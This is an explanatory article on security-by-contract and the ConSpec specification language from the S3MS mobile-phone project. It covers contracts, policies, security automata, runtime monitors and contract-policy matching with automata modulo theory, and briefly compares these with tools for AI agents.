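# ConSpec contracts and security-by-contract: from mobile applications to agent tools

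## What problem was security-by-contract meant to solve?

Security-by-contract is a scheme for running software from developers whom the device's owner has no particular reason to trust. A developer ships each application with a contract, which is a formal upper bound on the sensitive actions the application will take, such as sending text messages or opening network connections. The device holds a policy, a formal statement of the behaviour that its owner or operator accepts. Before running the application, the device checks whether the policy permits everything the contract permits. If so, the application runs without monitoring. If not, or if the application has no contract, the device can still run it but checks its sensitive calls as they happen.

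The European research project S3MS (Security of Software and Services for Mobile Systems) developed security-by-contract for mobile phones and published its main papers between 2007 and 2009. Its researchers wrote contracts and policies in one small language, ConSpec (Contract Specification Language). Those phones are long obsolete, but users of newer add-on software, including the tools and plugins that AI agents call, are in much the same position. A stranger's program needs access to something valuable, and someone has to decide whether to grant it.

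### Trust by signature

Fabio Massacci, the University of Trento professor who coordinated S3MS, said in an early 2008 interview, *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute*, that a new phone had more computing power than a PC of the late 1980s, but that third-party software on the average handset was "almost non existent". He said this was because mobile operators hesitated to allow outside software onto their phones without certification, which took so much time and money that it discouraged many developers.

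A program's digital signature, which showed who had vouched for it, determined what the program could do on the phone. Java ME, the edition of Java for small devices, ran downloadable programs called midlets. Martinelli, Massacci and colleagues explain that a midlet could take any security-relevant action if its signer was on the phone's list of trusted parties. If the signer was unknown, the phone asked the user to approve each such action separately.

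*Security by Contract on the .NET Platform*, by Desmet, Joosen and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement in Windows CE, Microsoft's system for handheld devices. In its stricter "two-tier" mode, a program had unrestricted access if its signature traced back to a certificate in the device's trusted store. If the certificate was in the untrusted store, the program could not use a fixed set of sensitive services. When the signer was unknown, or the signature was invalid or missing, the system asked the user whether to run the program, and if the user agreed, it ran with the same restrictions. The phone version of Microsoft's .NET runtime added no protection of its own because it lacked the access controls of the full PC version.

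Desmet and colleagues had two practical complaints about asking users to approve uncertified programs. The user wants to run a program as long as it behaves, but she cannot see what it does, so her answer to the prompt is a guess. Certification by a trusted third party would have spared her the prompt, but many of the developers were small companies that could not afford it, so their programs set off the prompts.

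The third problem, which they thought was the worst, was that a signature identifies a program's source but doesn't describe its behaviour. Commercial certifiers had already signed malware, and Windows CE would have let it through without the user noticing.

*Security-by-Contract* (Dragoni, Massacci and colleagues, 2007) describes the limits of the signature model for both users and developers. Suppose a phone has a payment service, and its owner wants to install an application for paying parking meters. She could accept or refuse the application, but she could not accept it and block large payments. If she trusted a company to make good games, she still had no way to rule out those that kept running when the battery fell below 20%. A developer who signed an application accepted responsibility for whatever the code did, but could not declare in advance which sensitive actions it would take.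 Developers therefore had to go through a slow process of convincing operators that their programs were harmless.

This account deserves some caution because it comes from researchers who were building the replacement. The claim that signing rules kept software off phones is an interpretation, and Dragoni and colleagues themselves call the security model only one of the reasons. The narrower point about signatures does not depend on that claim, because it follows directly from how the two platforms used them.

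### The S3MS project and its proposal

S3MS aimed to open the mobile software market to third-party applications "beyond the sandbox model", according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. A sandbox keeps a program away from sensitive resources. Massacci objected that the phone version could only allow a program nothing or everything. The project's official objective covers the whole life of an application, with languages for writing contracts, compilers that produce them, loaders that check them and runtime systems that enforce them. The new mechanism was meant to supplement existing phone security rather than replace it.

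The University of Trento coordinated the project, and CORDIS lists twelve other participants, including the universities KU Leuven, KTH in Stockholm and VU Amsterdam, the European laboratory of the Japanese operator DoCoMo, a Microsoft innovation centre in Aachen, and the Spanish mobile operator Retevisión Móvil. CORDIS's *Spotlight on EU projects in trust and security* gives the project's funding as EUR 2.4 million. This was less than the average of about EUR 3.8 million for the 37 trust and security projects that shared EUR 140 million from the EU between 2002 and 2006. The project demonstrated a prototype to companies in December 2007 and planned the final version for February 2008.

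In the central proposal of security-by-contract, Dragoni and colleagues argued that a signature should bind code to a contract as well as certify where the code came from. Desmet and colleagues describe the most direct way to do this. A trusted third party inspects the source code together with the contract. If it can guarantee that the application will not break the contract, it signs a combined hash of the two, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters either one. The cryptography is the same as in Windows CE, but the signer now vouches for a specific claim about behaviour, which a phone can compare with its owner's wishes. The contract also benefits the developer by marking the limit of what the firm has promised.

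This alone does not help a small company that cannot pay a certifier. Desmet and colleagues concede that third-party certification is still expensive under their scheme. Such a company would have to use the project's other options, which are having the phone check a proof or monitoring the application while it runs.

### What a contract and a policy describe

The owner or operator of a device sets a policy, which is an upper bound on what applications may do on it. An application's developer writes a contract, which is an upper bound on what that application will do. Desmet and colleagues give the example of an electronic tourist guide that a visitor downloads at a railway station. The guide's contract is that it will only use the navigation system and show a window on the screen. The visitor's policy forbids applications to use the network or any files outside their own installation directories,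 and allows everything else. The guide may run because its contract includes nothing that the policy forbids.

Both texts concern security-relevant events only. These are the calls that a contract or policy mentions, typically calls from the application into the phone's operating system or programming libraries, such as sending an SMS or opening a file. Whatever the application computes in between is outside the scheme's view. Dragoni and colleagues give a list of rules that either text might contain:

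- the application makes no calls to international numbers;
- it connects only to the domain it came from;
- it loads each image from the network only once;
- it sends no more than a given number of messages in each session.

A permission switch could enforce the ban on international calls but not the image rule, because whether a call is acceptable under that rule depends on the calls before it. The researchers therefore reasoned about traces, where a trace is the sequence of security-relevant events in one execution. A contract or policy defines a set of traces, and an application complies with it if every trace the application can produce is in that set.

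S3MS used security automata to describe such a set, which may be infinite. A security automaton is a state machine that reads events one at a time and has no transition for an event that would break the rule. For a limit of five text messages a day, the automaton needs six states, numbered 0 to 5 for the messages sent so far that day. Each sending event moves it up by one, and a new day returns it to 0. State 5 has no transition for sending, so the automaton rejects any trace with a sixth message on the same day. ConSpec is a notation for writing automata of this kind as text.

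The same automaton can also enforce a policy while a program runs. A monitor could do this in a separate process, but constant communication between the two processes slows execution. In *ConSpec*, Aktug and Naliuka (2007) therefore favour inlining, which means rewriting the program to include the checks around each security-relevant call.

The project's papers differ in how they define a contract, and the difference matters in practice. Dragoni and colleagues define it as a "complete and correct" specification of the application's security behaviour, which suggests an exact description. Desmet and colleagues define it as the worst case. The worst-case definition is easier for developers, because one who is unsure whether some rare branch of the code sends a message can declare the message anyway. However, a contract that declares more behaviour than necessary will comply with fewer policies.

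### Two forerunners

Proof-carrying code is the older of two ideas that S3MS built on. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the receiver of a program publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends the program along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Finding a proof can be slow and may need human help, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The receiver has to trust only its own policy and the small proof checker, and needs no signature or outside authority. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check nearly always fails, and if it passes, the altered program still obeys the policy. After the check, the code runs at full speed.

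To supply a proof, the producer has to know the policy in advance. Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2003), in *Model-Carrying Code*, objected that a producer cannot guess the policies of all its customers, and that customers may not want to reveal them. They added that practical difficulties had mostly confined the proofs to type and memory safety, which are much lower-level properties than a limit on text messages. Their alternative, first proposed in 2001, was to ship a model in place of the proof. A tool on the producer's side automatically extracts the model, which is a compact description of the program's security-relevant operations, their arguments and their order. In their version the operations were UNIX system calls.

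The argument for safety then splits in two. Write B(A) for the set of all behaviours of the application, B(M) for those the model allows and B(P) for those the policy allows. The receiver needs

B(A) ⊆ B(M) and B(M) ⊆ B(P),

and together they give B(A) ⊆ B(P), which is the thing the receiver cares about. The check of model against policy can be fully automatic, because a model is much simpler than a program. The check of application against model is hard for binary code, so Sekar and colleagues left it to run time: their system intercepts the program's system calls and stops the program if it departs from its model.

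Security-by-contract follows the same logic, with a contract in place of the model. S3MS adopted the idea that code travels with a claim about its behaviour, which is compared with the receiver's own policy before the code runs. From Necula it took one way of supporting the claim, a proof that the application complies with its contract. The producer can write this proof without knowing any customer's policy, which removes the guesswork that Sekar and colleagues had complained about. The project itself added a signature covering both code and contract, intended for phones that already checked signatures.

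The two lines of work also differ in what happens when a program's claim conflicts with the receiver's policy. In the model-carrying scheme, the receiver gets a summary of the conflicts and either discards the program or relaxes the policy. S3MS leaves the policy unchanged and monitors the application.

### Alice and her five messages

Aktug and Naliuka explain the whole process through one example. Alice wants to install applications on her phone from companies she does not know. Her policy is that an application may send at most five SMS messages a day. Company Alpha makes Weather, which sends one SMS to the operator's weather service every morning at a time the user picks, then displays the forecast it receives. Company Beta makes HappyBirthday, which sends a greeting to every contact in the address book whose birthday it is.

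During development, neither company has heard of Alice or her limit of five, but both know that users care about the number of messages, so both write contracts about it. Alpha's contract promises one message a day. Beta cannot name a figure, because it depends on the address book of whoever installs the program, so its contract promises one message to each contact who has a birthday. This is also the stage for producing evidence that each program keeps its contract. A trusted third party can analyse the code on powerful machines, with help from the developer's notes and specifications, and then sign. The developer can attach a proof instead, or build a monitor into the program if no analysis succeeds.

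When Alice installs a program, her phone checks whether her policy allows every trace the program's contract allows. This check is called matching. Weather's contract limits it to one message a day and Alice's policy allows five, so Weather passes and runs unmodified. HappyBirthday fails because its contract would let it send six messages on a day with six birthdays.

Failing the match doesn't mean HappyBirthday is likely to break Alice's policy. If she has 300 contacts whose birthdays fall at random through the year, there is only about a 7% chance that six or more of them share a birthday. But matching rejects any contract that allows even one forbidden trace, however rare. A scheme that refused every unmatched application would therefore turn away a good deal of harmless software. S3MS avoids this by letting HappyBirthday onto the phone with a monitor for Alice's policy inlined in it.

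Weather runs without a monitor and so has no monitoring overhead. HappyBirthday runs a little slower but otherwise behaves as Beta wrote it until it tries to send a sixth message. In Aktug and Naliuka's account, the monitor then terminates the program. In the .NET version by Desmet and colleagues, the monitor cancels the call. Either way, the sixth message is not sent and Alice's limit holds.

The example partly answers the complaint about the cost of signatures. Beta got its program onto the phone without persuading a certifier that it would stay within five messages, because the monitor enforced the limit. A developer with no contract at all could do the same, though its code would run more slowly and occasionally stop abruptly. The gain on prompts is less certain. The phone never asked Alice about either application, but only because she already had a policy, and writing a policy is harder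 than answering yes or no. Sekar and colleagues had met this difficulty in their own scheme. Choosing a policy takes some knowledge of security, and they suggested that users without it rely on a system administrator to set one. On a phone, the natural candidate was the mobile operator, whose caution Massacci had blamed for the shortage of software.

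## How does a ConSpec specification describe behaviour?

A ConSpec specification, whether a contract or a policy, contains variables that record what an application has done so far. Its rules define when each kind of sensitive call is acceptable and how the call changes the variables.

### The parts of a specification

The following text, written for illustration, allows an application five text messages in each run:

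```
MAXINT 10
MAXLEN 160
SCOPE Session
SECURITY STATE
    int sent = 0;
BEFORE SMS.Send(string number, string text) PERFORM
    sent < 5 -> { sent = sent + 1; }
```

The first two lines set the maximum value of an integer (`MAXINT`) and the maximum length of a string (`MAXLEN`). Since integers in ConSpec start at zero, these limits give every integer or string variable a finite number of possible values.

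The `SCOPE` line sets which calls the variables track. `Session` covers one run of one application, so the count returns to zero each time the application starts. `Multisession` covers all runs of one application, and `Global` covers all applications on the device. `Object`, followed by the name of a class, covers the lifetime of each object of that class. With `Multisession` and `Global`, the author also declares which variables keep their values from one run to the next.

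The security state is the list of variables and their initial values. They can be booleans, integers or strings.

The rest of the text consists of event clauses. Each clause names a method by its class, name and argument types. The types are necessary because a class can have several methods with the same name, and each clause covers only one of them. A modifier in front of the method sets when the rule applies. `BEFORE` means the check happens when the application makes the call, before the call takes effect. `AFTER` means it happens once the call has returned normally, so the rule can use the returned value. `EXCEPTIONAL` covers calls that end in an error.

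The word `PERFORM` introduces pairs, each consisting of a guard and an update. A guard is a condition on the arguments of the call, the security state and, in an `AFTER` clause, the returned value. It can use arithmetic and comparisons and read the fields of objects, but evaluating it has no side effects. Strings can only be tested for equality or for whether one begins with the other. A guard can therefore confine an application to one directory, since all paths in it begin the same way, but it cannot select files by extension. An update either assigns new values to the variables or is `skip`, which leaves them unchanged.

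The guards in a clause apply from top to bottom, and the first true guard determines the update. If no guard is true, the event is forbidden unless the clause ends with an `ELSE` branch. In the example, `sent < 5` is false at the sixth call to `SMS.Send` and the clause has no other guard, so the application may not send the message.

An application may therefore call a method that has no clause as often as it likes, but it may call a method that has a clause only when a guard is true. To ban a method completely, an author writes a clause whose guard is always false. Under the formal definition, a contract with no clause about network connections does not rule them out. To limit the tourist guide to the navigation system and a window, its contract would need a clause to exclude every other sensitive call.

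### Reading a file and asking to connect

Aktug and Naliuka illustrate the language with a policy on files and connections. An application must not overwrite local files, and once it has opened an existing file it needs the user's approval before it connects to the network. The scope is `Session`. The security state has two booleans, `accessed` and `permission`, which are both false at the start. The policy has three clauses:

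| Event | Guard | Update |
|---|---|---|
| `BEFORE File.Open` | the mode is "CreateNew" | none |
| | the mode is "Open" and the access is "OpenRead" | `accessed` becomes true |
| `BEFORE Connection.Open` | `accessed` is false | `permission` becomes false |
| | `accessed` and `permission` are both true | `permission` becomes false |
| `AFTER GUI.AskConnect` | the answer is "Yes" | `permission` becomes true |

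Suppose an application reads a file and then tries to connect several times:

| Event | Outcome | `accessed` | `permission` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application starts | | false | false |
| It opens an existing file for reading | allowed, second guard | true | false |
| It tries to open a connection | refused, no guard is true | true | false |
| It asks the user, who answers "Yes" | allowed | true | true |
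| It opens a connection | allowed, second guard | true | false |
| It tries to open another connection | refused, no guard is true | true | false |

Each approval allows only one connection, because the update sets `permission` back to false just before the connection opens. Opening an existing file for writing satisfies neither guard of the first clause, so it is forbidden without a separate rule against overwriting.

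The table is for a monitor that only cancels forbidden calls. If the monitor ended the program instead, this application would stop at its first forbidden call, so it would have to ask before it tried to connect.

The policy also treats a refusal as a violation, which its English version does not suggest. The clause for `AskConnect` has a guard for "Yes" but none for "No", so if Alice declines the connection, no guard is true and the application violates the policy by receiving her answer. *Provably Correct Runtime Monitoring*, by Aktug, Dam and Gurov, uses a revised version in which a refusal sets `permission` to false and the application can carry on.

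The other problem is that approval can come too early. Suppose Alice approves a connection before the application has opened any of her files. The application then reads one and connects. Both variables are true at that point, so the policy allows the connection. On the natural reading of the English rule, however, the approval should come after the file access. Resetting `permission` whenever the application opens an existing file would fix this, but the revised version does not do so.

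### A limit of 1000 bytes

Desmet and colleagues give a policy that limits how much data an application can send over the network. It has one variable, `bytesSent`, which starts at 0, and two clauses for the method `Socket.Send`.

The `BEFORE` clause has two guards. The first allows the call if the application has passed no data array. It has to come first because the second guard reads the array's length. The second guard allows the call if `bytesSent` plus that length is at most 1000, which assumes that the whole array will be sent. The `AFTER` clause then increases `bytesSent` by the number of bytes that the method reports it has sent, which may be fewer than the application asked for.

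Suppose the application has sent 950 bytes and tries to send 55 more. The sum is 1005, so neither guard is true and the policy forbids the call. A call with 50 bytes would pass and bring the count to exactly 1000.

The meaning of the limit depends on the scope:

- With `Session`, each run of an application can send 1000 bytes. An application that starts ten times can send 10,000.
- With `Multisession`, all runs of one application share the 1000 bytes. Nothing in the policy ever lowers the count, so once the application has used up its allowance it can never send anything again.
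- With `Global`, all applications on the device share the 1000 bytes.

Desmet and colleagues describe only these three scopes. With Aktug and Naliuka's `Object` scope, the same limit could apply to each socket separately, so an application could avoid it by opening a new socket.

ConSpec's main addition to earlier policy languages was scope. Case studies in the S3MS project had shown that many realistic policies concern an application's whole history, but most policy languages could not distinguish the current run from earlier ones. Alice's limit of five messages, for example, needs the `Multisession` scope, because an application could evade a `Session` limit by restarting.

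The policy must also detect when a new day begins, which is harder. A guard can use only the security state and the values that come with the call, so it cannot look up the date, which would have to be supplied by some call. Aktug and Naliuka state Alice's policy only in English, and their published grammar offers no direct way to write it.

The formal guarantees cover less than the language can express. Aktug and Naliuka define monitoring for the `Session` scope, and Aktug and colleagues leave scope out of their proofs. Both papers also assume single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time. A program with two threads could exceed the byte limit. If each thread tries to send 50 bytes when the count is 950, both can pass the check before either updates the count, and the total reaches 1050.

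### The automaton behind the text

ConSpec has a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what each text means. Aktug and Naliuka define the meaning of a text as a security automaton (Q, A, δ, q₀):

- Q is the set of states. Each state assigns a value to every variable in the security state. The file policy has two booleans and therefore four states. The 1000-byte policy needs one state for each count from 0 to 1000.
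- q₀ is the initial state, in which each variable has its declared starting value.
- A is the set of security-relevant events. It has two parts, A♭ for calls and A♯ for returns. An event in A♭ consists of the class, the method, the values of the arguments and the contents of the heap, which is the memory that holds the program's objects. An event in A♯ also includes the returned value and the heap after the call. A special mark stands in for the returned value if the method returns nothing or ends in an error.
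- δ is the transition function. It takes a state and an event and gives the next state. It is a partial function, which means that for some pairs it gives no result.

The rule about guards becomes the definition of δ. For a state q and an event a, let G₁, …, Gₘ be the guards of the clause for that event and U₁, …, Uₘ the updates. Then

δ(q, a) = Uᵢ(q, a), where i is the smallest number for which Gᵢ(q, a) is true.

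If no guard is true, δ(q, a) is undefined and the automaton cannot read the event. An `ELSE` branch is a final guard that is always true.

The automaton's language L is the set of all event sequences that it can read from q₀. Using L as the set of acceptable traces creates a difficulty with returns. A monitor can intervene before a call happens, but it observes a returned value only after the method has finished. If the policy excluded every trace that contained an unacceptable return, no monitor could enforce it, because the return would already have happened.

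Aktug and Naliuka therefore define the policy by a slightly larger set, the enforcement language:

L ∪ L·A♯

The acceptable traces are the sequences in L, with or without one more return event at the end. A trace may therefore end with a return that the automaton cannot read, but no security-relevant event may follow it. In the original file policy, a trace that ends when Alice answers "No" is acceptable, but it becomes unacceptable if the application then opens even a harmless new file. Aktug and colleagues express the same idea by adding an undefined state, with transitions into it for forbidden returns and none out of it.

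A run may end in any state of the automaton, so a ConSpec specification can only forbid behaviour. For example, it can forbid an application from opening a second connection, but it cannot require the application to close the first.

The automaton is usually far larger than the text. Each possible file path gives a different event, so even the file policy, with its four states, has an enormous number of transitions. Aktug and colleagues therefore also define a symbolic automaton, which has only one state and uses variables instead of listing their possible values. Each guard in the text becomes one transition, labelled with its condition, the negations of the guards above it, and its update. Their version of the file policy needs five transitions.

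### What each restriction is for

ConSpec leaves out much that a programmer would expect, including loops and variables that refer to objects. The reason is that the project wanted to use the same text for three tasks: analysing an application's code before it runs (static analysis), monitoring it while it runs, and matching its contract against a policy. In an appendix, Aktug and Naliuka list which constructs each task can handle:

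| Construct | Static analysis | Monitoring | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Object` and `Session` scope | yes | yes | yes |
| `Multisession` and `Global` scope | no | yes | yes |
| Booleans in the state | yes | yes | yes |
| Bounded integers and strings in the state | no | yes | yes |
| Unbounded integers and strings in the state | no | yes | no |
| Object references and lists in the state | no | yes | no |
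| Assignments in updates | yes | yes | yes |
| Local variables, conditional branches and loops in updates | no | yes | no |

A monitor can handle everything in the table because it only has to compute the next state for the current event. If S3MS had needed only monitoring, ConSpec could have been an ordinary programming language.

ConSpec bounds integers and strings so that the automaton has a finite number of states. This makes matching possible, which means checking mechanically whether one automaton allows everything that another does. ConSpec bans loops to keep updates simple. Aktug explains in *Algorithmic Verification Techniques for Mobile Code* that simple updates allow a tool to automatically generate proofs that a program contains a correct monitor.

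A method can have only one clause for each modifier. This rule makes the automaton deterministic, so a state and an event never lead to two different next states. If a method had two `BEFORE` clauses, they could specify conflicting updates. The rule also makes policies harder to combine. If Alice wants both a limit on messages and a ban on sending them after an application has read her files, she cannot just join the two policy texts. Someone has to merge the two clauses for `SMS.Send` into one, and if each has two guards, the merged clause may need four.

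Matching also excludes some policies that people plausibly want. One rule from Dragoni and colleagues was that an application loads each image from the network only once. A general version of this rule needs a list of the addresses already loaded, and the table allows lists only for monitoring. Aktug and Naliuka acknowledge that lists and object references would be useful for real policies.

Static analysis is the most restrictive task. According to the table, it cannot handle even a bounded counter, so it could not handle the five-message example above. An author could instead encode the count in three booleans, which have eight combinations, but the result would be hard to read.

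The grammar differs from the table by permitting local variables in updates, which the table excludes from matching. It also permits guards that read object fields, although the paper says that conditions on heap objects make matching undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The 1000-byte policy reads an array's length, so by that remark it suits monitoring better than matching, unless the matcher treats the length as a number that comes with the call.

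### Expressiveness and proof: PSLang and Polymer

ConSpec is a cut-down version of PSLang, a language that Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider designed for run-time monitoring. PSLang already had state variables and the three modifiers, but its updates were pieces of Java-like code that could call functions. This made monitors easy to build, because a tool could copy the updates almost directly into the target program, but it also made policies hard to reason about. A policy was supposed to represent a security automaton, but PSLang's designers never specified how to derive the automaton from the policy text.

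Aktug and Naliuka argue that matching would be undecidable in such a powerful language. Aktug and colleagues say it would also be undecidable whether a program obeys a policy and whether a tool has inserted a monitor correctly. The language also lacked a formal semantics, so there was no precise claim of correctness to prove.

Polymer is more expressive still. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2005), in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer*, describe a system in which each policy is a Java class. When an application attempts a sensitive call, the policy returns one of six suggestions:

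- the call is irrelevant to the policy;
- the call is acceptable;
- the monitor should run some other code first and then ask again;
- the monitor should skip the call and return a substitute value;
- the monitor should refuse the call with an error that the application can handle;
- the monitor should stop the application.

A ConSpec policy can only allow a call or forbid it. Bauer and colleagues used Polymer's extra options to write a policy of about 1800 lines for e-mail programs. It sends a backup copy of every outgoing message and adds "SPAM:" to the subject of incoming mail that fails a filter. ConSpec can't express either behaviour, because both change what the application does. Polymer policies can also query other policies and combine their answers, which avoids the manual merging that ConSpec requires.

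Aktug and Naliuka object that Polymer, like PSLang, has no formal semantics, so nobody can prove that its monitors are correct. This is too strong, because they cite a 2004 technical report, and by 2005 Bauer and colleagues had published a formal semantics for a simplified core of Polymer, with a proof that the core is type-safe. The semantics showed that sensitive calls go unchecked while a policy is still starting up.

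However, type safety does not show that a tool has inserted a monitor correctly into a real Java program. The objection about matching also still applies, because a Polymer policy can contain arbitrary Java code. Checking whether a contract fits within a policy would then mean comparing two arbitrary programs. This objection was decisive for S3MS, which relied on matching contracts against policies.

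Aniketos, a later European project, made a similar trade-off when it needed a language for security requirements on web services that combine components from several providers. Asim, González Zarzosa and colleagues compared ConSpec with several alternatives in *A Policy Specification Language for Composite Services*, including XACML, the standard language for access-control policies. They chose ConSpec, though it was less expressive than some of the others, because software could reason about it automatically. Aniketos needed this to check whether a provider could meet a customer's requirements.

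The project then had to extend the language, because the original's events were method calls within a single program. Asim and colleagues added events for whole services. One of these, the start of a service, carries the date and time, which Alice's daily limit lacked. Another of their examples allows a payment service to run only if its trustworthiness score is at least 90%. The guard calls a function to get the score, which the original grammar does not allow.

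Asim and colleagues also describe ConSpec policies as simple to learn and easy to interpret, but they report no tests with users. One of their own examples counts against this claim. The policy is meant to prevent an application from sending data over an unencrypted connection once it has opened a file called Secret.dat. Its clause for opening files has a single guard, which is true when the file is Secret.dat, and no `ELSE` branch. Under ConSpec's rules, the policy therefore forbids the application from opening any other file. This is the same mistake as the missing "No" in the file policy, and specialists who knew the language well wrote both policies.

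## How does a phone check a contract against its policy?

A contract matches a policy when the policy allows every trace that the contract allows. If L(C) is the set of traces the contract allows and L(P) is the set the policy allows, the phone has to establish that

L(C) ⊆ L(P).

Both sets are usually infinite, so the phone cannot go through the traces one by one. It searches for a counterexample instead, which is a trace that the contract allows and the policy forbids. If L(P)ᶜ is the set of traces the policy forbids, the contract matches exactly when

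L(C) ∩ L(P)ᶜ = ∅.

### Complement and product

Automata turn this into a finite search. In the previous section, a security automaton had no transition for a forbidden event. To prepare a policy for matching, a tool adds an error state to its automaton, along with a transition to that state wherever one was missing. The automaton can never leave the error state, so the policy allows exactly those traces that never reach it.

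An automaton for the complement, L(P)ᶜ, has the same states and transitions as the automaton for L(P), but it accepts the traces that end in the error state instead of those that stay out of it.

The tool then combines the contract's automaton and the complement into a product automaton, which runs both on the same events. Each of its states is a pair (c, p), where c is the contract's current state and p is the policy's. If a sequence of events leads to a pair in which the policy is in its error state and the contract is not, that sequence is a counterexample, because the application could produce it without breaking its contract. If no sequence leads to such a pair, the contract matches the policy.

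This relies on the application keeping its contract, which matching takes for granted.

### Conditions in place of single calls

An ordinary finite automaton needs a separate transition for each event, so even the rule "connect only to https addresses" would need one for every address that begins with "https://". ConSpec limits string length, which makes the number of transitions finite, but with addresses of up to 160 characters no phone could store them all.

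Massacci and Siahaan (2009), in *Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)*, put a logical condition on each transition instead, as in the symbolic automata of the previous section. A single transition with the condition "the call opens a connection and the address begins with https" stands for every call that satisfies it. They define an automaton modulo theory as a tuple ⟨E, T, Σ, S, s₀, Δ, F⟩:

- S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state and F is the set of accepting states.
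- E is a finite set of formulas, which serve as the conditions.
- Δ ⊆ S × E × S is the set of transitions. Each one leads from one state to another under a formula.
- Σ is the vocabulary of the formulas, meaning the function and predicate symbols they can use.
- T is the theory, a set of axioms that fixes what the symbols mean. The laws of arithmetic are an example.

In an ordinary product, two transitions combine if they carry the same event. Here the transitions have conditions, so a contract transition with condition e_C and a policy transition with condition e_P combine if a single call could satisfy both, which means that the formula e_C ∧ e_P has a solution. For instance, a download can be both "at most 512 KB" and "at most 1024 KB", but not both "at most 512 KB" and "more than 1024 KB". The matching program checks this with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines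 whether any values make a formula true under a given theory.

The solver can treat protocol(url) as an unknown function and use only the fact that a function has one value for each input. This is enough to show that the protocol of one address cannot be both "http" and "https". Checking a ban on communication when the battery is below 30% needs arithmetic on fractions, and checking limits on file size, such as 500 KB for a jpeg, uses arithmetic on whole numbers.

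The choice of theory affects how long the check takes. Solvers can handle the unknown functions and the arithmetic on fractions in polynomial time, but whole-number arithmetic is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every formula. Massacci and Siahaan say that most policies of practical interest need only the polynomial theories, although their own file-size example is in the harder class. The difference probably matters little for conditions this short.

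The variables in a condition take their values from the current call, and the automaton does not keep those values afterwards. Any information a rule needs from earlier calls must therefore be part of the state, so a counter still needs a separate state for each value.

### The contact list, worked by hand

Massacci and Siahaan use two rules about the contact list on a Java phone. The strict rule forbids an application to open any connection after it has opened the contact list. The looser rule lets it then connect only to https addresses. For these rules, the only calls that matter are those that open the list or open a connection.

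| Rule | Current state | Condition on the call | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | s₀ (list not opened yet) | opens a connection | s₀ |
| | s₀ | opens the list | s₁ |
| | s₁ (list opened) | opens the list | s₁ |
| | s₁ | opens a connection | error |
| Https only | h₀ (list not opened yet) | opens a connection | h₀ |
| | h₀ | opens the list | h₁ |
| | h₁ (list opened) | opens the list | h₁ |
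| | h₁ | opens a connection to an https address | h₁ |
| | h₁ | opens a connection to any other address | error |

Suppose the strict rule is the contract and the https rule is the policy. The search starts at the pair (s₀, h₀), where each automaton has two transitions, making four combinations. Two are impossible, because one call cannot open both the list and a connection. The search stays at (s₀, h₀) if both automata read a connection, and moves to (s₁, h₁) if both read the opening of the list.

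From s₁ the contract allows only opening the list again. The search can ignore the contract's other transition from s₁, which leads to its error state. The policy has three transitions from h₁, but the two for connections cannot combine with a call that opens the list. The third can, and the combined transition leads back to (s₁, h₁).

No pairs remain to visit, and the search never reached the policy's error state, so the contract matches. The search called the solver seven times, four at the first pair and three at the second.

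Now swap the two, so that the contract promises only https connections and the policy forbids all connections once the list is open. The search again goes from (h₀, s₀) to (h₁, s₁). This time the contract allows a connection to an https address, and the policy has a transition for connections of any kind, which leads to its error state. One call can satisfy both conditions, for example a connection to https://example.org. The counterexample has two events:

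1. The application opens the contact list.
2. It opens a connection to https://example.org.

The contract allows this trace because the address uses https, but the policy forbids it because the application has already opened the contact list, so the match fails.

### Searching without building the product

The hand calculation followed the method that Massacci and Siahaan (2009) describe in *Inclusion Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)*. Their program creates each pair only when the search reaches it, and never builds the whole product, which could be too large for a phone's memory.

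The search is depth-first. From the current pair, the program takes each combination of a contract transition and a policy transition and uses the solver to check whether one call could satisfy both conditions. If so, it continues from the resulting pair, unless it has already visited that pair. When it has tried every combination at a pair, it goes back to the previous one. It marks each visited pair as either on the current path or fully explored.

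Creating pairs on demand can save a lot of work. If a contract and a policy each allow 100 text messages, each automaton needs 101 counting states, for 0 to 100 messages, which makes 10,201 possible pairs. But both counters start at zero and go up together, so an application that keeps its contract can reach only 101 of those pairs.

The program can report two kinds of failure. One is a policy violation, which means the search has reached the policy's error state, as in the swapped example.

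An availability violation is a breach of a policy that requires something to happen. Automata modulo theory extend Büchi automata, which read infinite traces and accept a trace if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A policy can therefore require an application to eventually use every permission it requests. An application that asks for permission to open https connections and never opens one would break this requirement without making a forbidden call. Since the product has a finite number of pairs, a trace can go on forever only by going round a cycle. The program therefore starts another depth-first search from each suspect pair to see whether a path leads back to it. If one does, and the cycle does not involve the policy's error state, the program reports an availability violation.

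ConSpec policies can only forbid behaviour, so matching a contract against one cannot produce an availability violation, in which an application fails to do something required. Monitoring could not fix such a violation either, because cancelling calls cannot make an application act.

Matching takes time linear in the size of the product, not counting the solver's time on each question. In her doctoral thesis at Trento, *Security-by-Contract using Automata Modulo Theory* (2010), Siahaan therefore calls matching computationally tractable. However, the product can have as many states as the number in the contract multiplied by the number in the policy. Massacci and Siahaan keep it small by treating a contract as a list of separate rules, such as one for connections and one for messages, and comparing each with the corresponding rule in the policy.

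In the prototype, another computer converts the contract and the policy into automata and complements the policy, and the phone does the search. The solver uses the libraries behind two existing verification tools, NuSMV and MathSAT. The researchers passed formulas to it as plain text, which added some parsing time but made the solver easy to replace. The program can avoid some solver calls by comparing method names, for example to distinguish a call that opens a connection from one that sends a message. It can also store earlier answers, since the same pair of conditions often comes up again during the search.

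### Simulation as an alternative

Complementing a policy is easy only if its automaton is deterministic. If an event can lead from one state to several, the complement can be exponentially larger than the original. The inclusion method therefore accepts only deterministic policies.

*Simulation Matching Implementation of Automata Modulo Theory (AMT)* (Massacci and Siahaan, 2009) presents another matcher, which needs no complement and also accepts nondeterministic policies. It checks whether the policy can simulate the contract, which means following it step by step. Both automata start in their initial states. For every transition the contract could take, with condition e_C, the policy must have a transition whose condition e_P holds for every call that satisfies e_C. Both automata then move to their next states and the check repeats. The contract matches if the policy always has a transition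 that covers the contract's next move.

The solver therefore checks whether two conditions can be true together for inclusion, and whether one condition implies the other for simulation.

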